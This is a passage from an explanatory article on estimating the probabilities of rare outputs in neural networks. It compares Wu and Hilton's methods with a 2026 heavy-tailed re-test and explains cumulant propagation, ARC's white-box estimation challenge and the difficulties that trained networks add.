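A tenfold overestimate costs 1.4, while a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Naive sampling would almost always return zero, so after this adjustment it amounts to guessing the best constant. The table gives average losses, where lower is better:

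| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

GLD was barely better than a constant. Its fitted formula could have corrected a tail that was uniformly too thin, so the bigger problem is probably that μ and σ contain little information about which tokens are rarest.

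QLD did better, but its advantage over a constant shrank from 0.80 in the one-layer model to 0.46 in the four-layer model, where it did worse than GLD on three of the eight input distributions. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. More samples would have fixed an uneven split between a and b, so they attribute the plateau to the independence assumption.

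Importance sampling has a different weakness. It has to find inputs that produce the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if we treat the outputs as random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives another example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, we can estimate its probability as 10⁻¹⁸ from about 3 million samples. We don't need to search for an actual catastrophe, but we do need a good reason to believe that the conditions are independent.

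### A 2026 re-test with heavier tails

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the methods on the same models and input distributions, but without first adjusting the estimates to known probabilities, an adjustment that wouldn't be possible in practice. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no inputs that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but systematically overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The scale-mixture example also gives an overestimate, though other kinds of dependence could cause one too.

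Parulekar and Liu's own method fits a distribution to the whitened activations and explores its tail in stages. Each stage might draw random activations, keep the 10% that come closest to producing the target output, then make randomly perturbed copies of those for the next stage. Nine such stages would reach an event with probability 10⁻⁹. The method models the coordinates as independent, each with a heavy-tailed t-distribution. When Parulekar and Liu used a Gaussian instead, the loss during tuning was typically about five times higher. This is fairly direct evidence that a Gaussian is a poor model of these tails, at least in small models with artificial inputs.

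Under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD in the one- and four-layer models and tied with it in the two-layer model. QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

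The new method still badly underestimated some tokens, most visibly with hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced this to a mismatch in the fitted tails. Independent t-distributions allow each coordinate to be extreme but can't represent coordinates that tend to be extreme together. The rarest true probabilities are also uncertain, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four wins, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

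### Carrying a distribution through the network

In the longer term, ARC aims to calculate the activation distribution from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs. The calculation starts from a known input distribution and updates an approximate description of the activations at every layer. In the simplest version, covariance propagation, this description is a multivariate Gaussian.

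A linear layer with weight matrix W is easy to handle. It changes the mean from μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix from Σ to WΣWᵀ, which is exact for any distribution. The approximation enters at the nonlinearity. The method treats the pre-activations as Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of each output from one-dimensional integrals. For two different units i and j, the new covariance is approximately

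cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ,

where cᵢ is the average slope of the nonlinearity over unit i's inputs. The method then replaces the true output distribution with a Gaussian that has the calculated mean and covariance. This step is called a Gaussian closure.

The closure discards everything else about the outputs. If a standard normal value passes through a ReLU, the output is exactly zero half the time and has a skewness of 1.6. The Gaussian that replaces it has the correct mean of 0.40 and variance of 0.34, but it has no skew and puts a quarter of its probability below zero, even though ReLU outputs are never negative.

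The next layer sums many of these outputs, which usually brings the result closer to a Gaussian. But even a small remaining skew noticeably affects the probability of rare events. A gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1 exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations nearly six times as often as a Gaussian does.

Cumulant propagation keeps more of the distribution's shape than a Gaussian fit does. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three coordinates' deviations from their means, and it measures skew and three-way dependence. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero above second order, so K = 2 is the Gaussian closure. The computation required grows quickly with K. At third order, a layer of 256 units already has 2.8 million distinct cumulants,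 and a layer of 4,096 has about 11 billion.

### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this to untrained ReLU perceptrons with Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm takes one network's weights and estimates that network's average output over inputs. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. For high enough accuracy and a fixed depth, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling.

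The algorithm achieves this only if it treats each unit's variance and higher moments separately from the relationships between units. The covariance between two units is usually small, so the first term of a series approximates it well. Using only the first term for a unit's variance, which isn't small, leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

At width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations, but the unoptimised code often ran slower than sampling.

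Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often a unit's value exceeds 3 in a network with four hidden layers. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation. Sampling is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. The relative error of cumulant propagation stayed under 30% for probabilities down to about 2 in a million, and the method was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was close to 2 in 100 million.

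One alternative, which resembled GLD, estimated each unit's mean and variance from samples and then used a normal curve with those values to estimate the probability. Calculating the mean and variance by cumulant propagation gave similar results, so most of the error came from the normal curve's tail, even though the network was untrained and its activations should have been unusually close to Gaussian. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples reduced the error, and calculating that cumulant from the weights reduced it further.

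Depth is a problem for cumulant propagation. With eight hidden layers at width 256, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest in 2026 to find better algorithms, and predicts in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best ones will avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*.

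The entry described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the public test networks. It used the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network. This is only one result, but it suggests that choosing inputs well is still competitive at this depth.

### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works when each higher order matters less than the one before. In a random network, every unit mixes many others, which makes this likely. Training can produce units that respond to a single rare feature, and for these the pattern reverses. For the earlier example of a feature that is on 1% of the time, the table adds the next two standardised cumulants to the skewness (order 3) and excess kurtosis (order 4):

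| Order | One feature | Sum of 1,000 independent features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 95 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 880 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 7,300 | 0.007 |

Stopping at the third or fourth order is reasonable for the sum but does not work for the single feature. Tracking every higher-order cumulant would take far too much computation, so an algorithm for trained networks needs information about which ones matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proposes supplying this information as "advice", which identifies the important deviations from a Gaussian and is updated at every training step. For the single feature above, the advice would only need to include the feature's direction and how often it is on.

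In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights was trained. For these networks, the advice is a set of coefficients that describe the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs. The remaining difficulty was adding up the many terms these coefficients generate.

Wu and colleagues also used the Gaussian closure to train a small network to imitate a random one, minimising the calculated error instead of a sampled one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights stopped being random.

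Cumulant propagation is also hard to apply to language models because it starts from an input distribution with a known formula, and text doesn't have one. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem. GLD and QLD avoid this problem by starting from recorded activations, but they have to extrapolate the tail from a sample that doesn't reach it.
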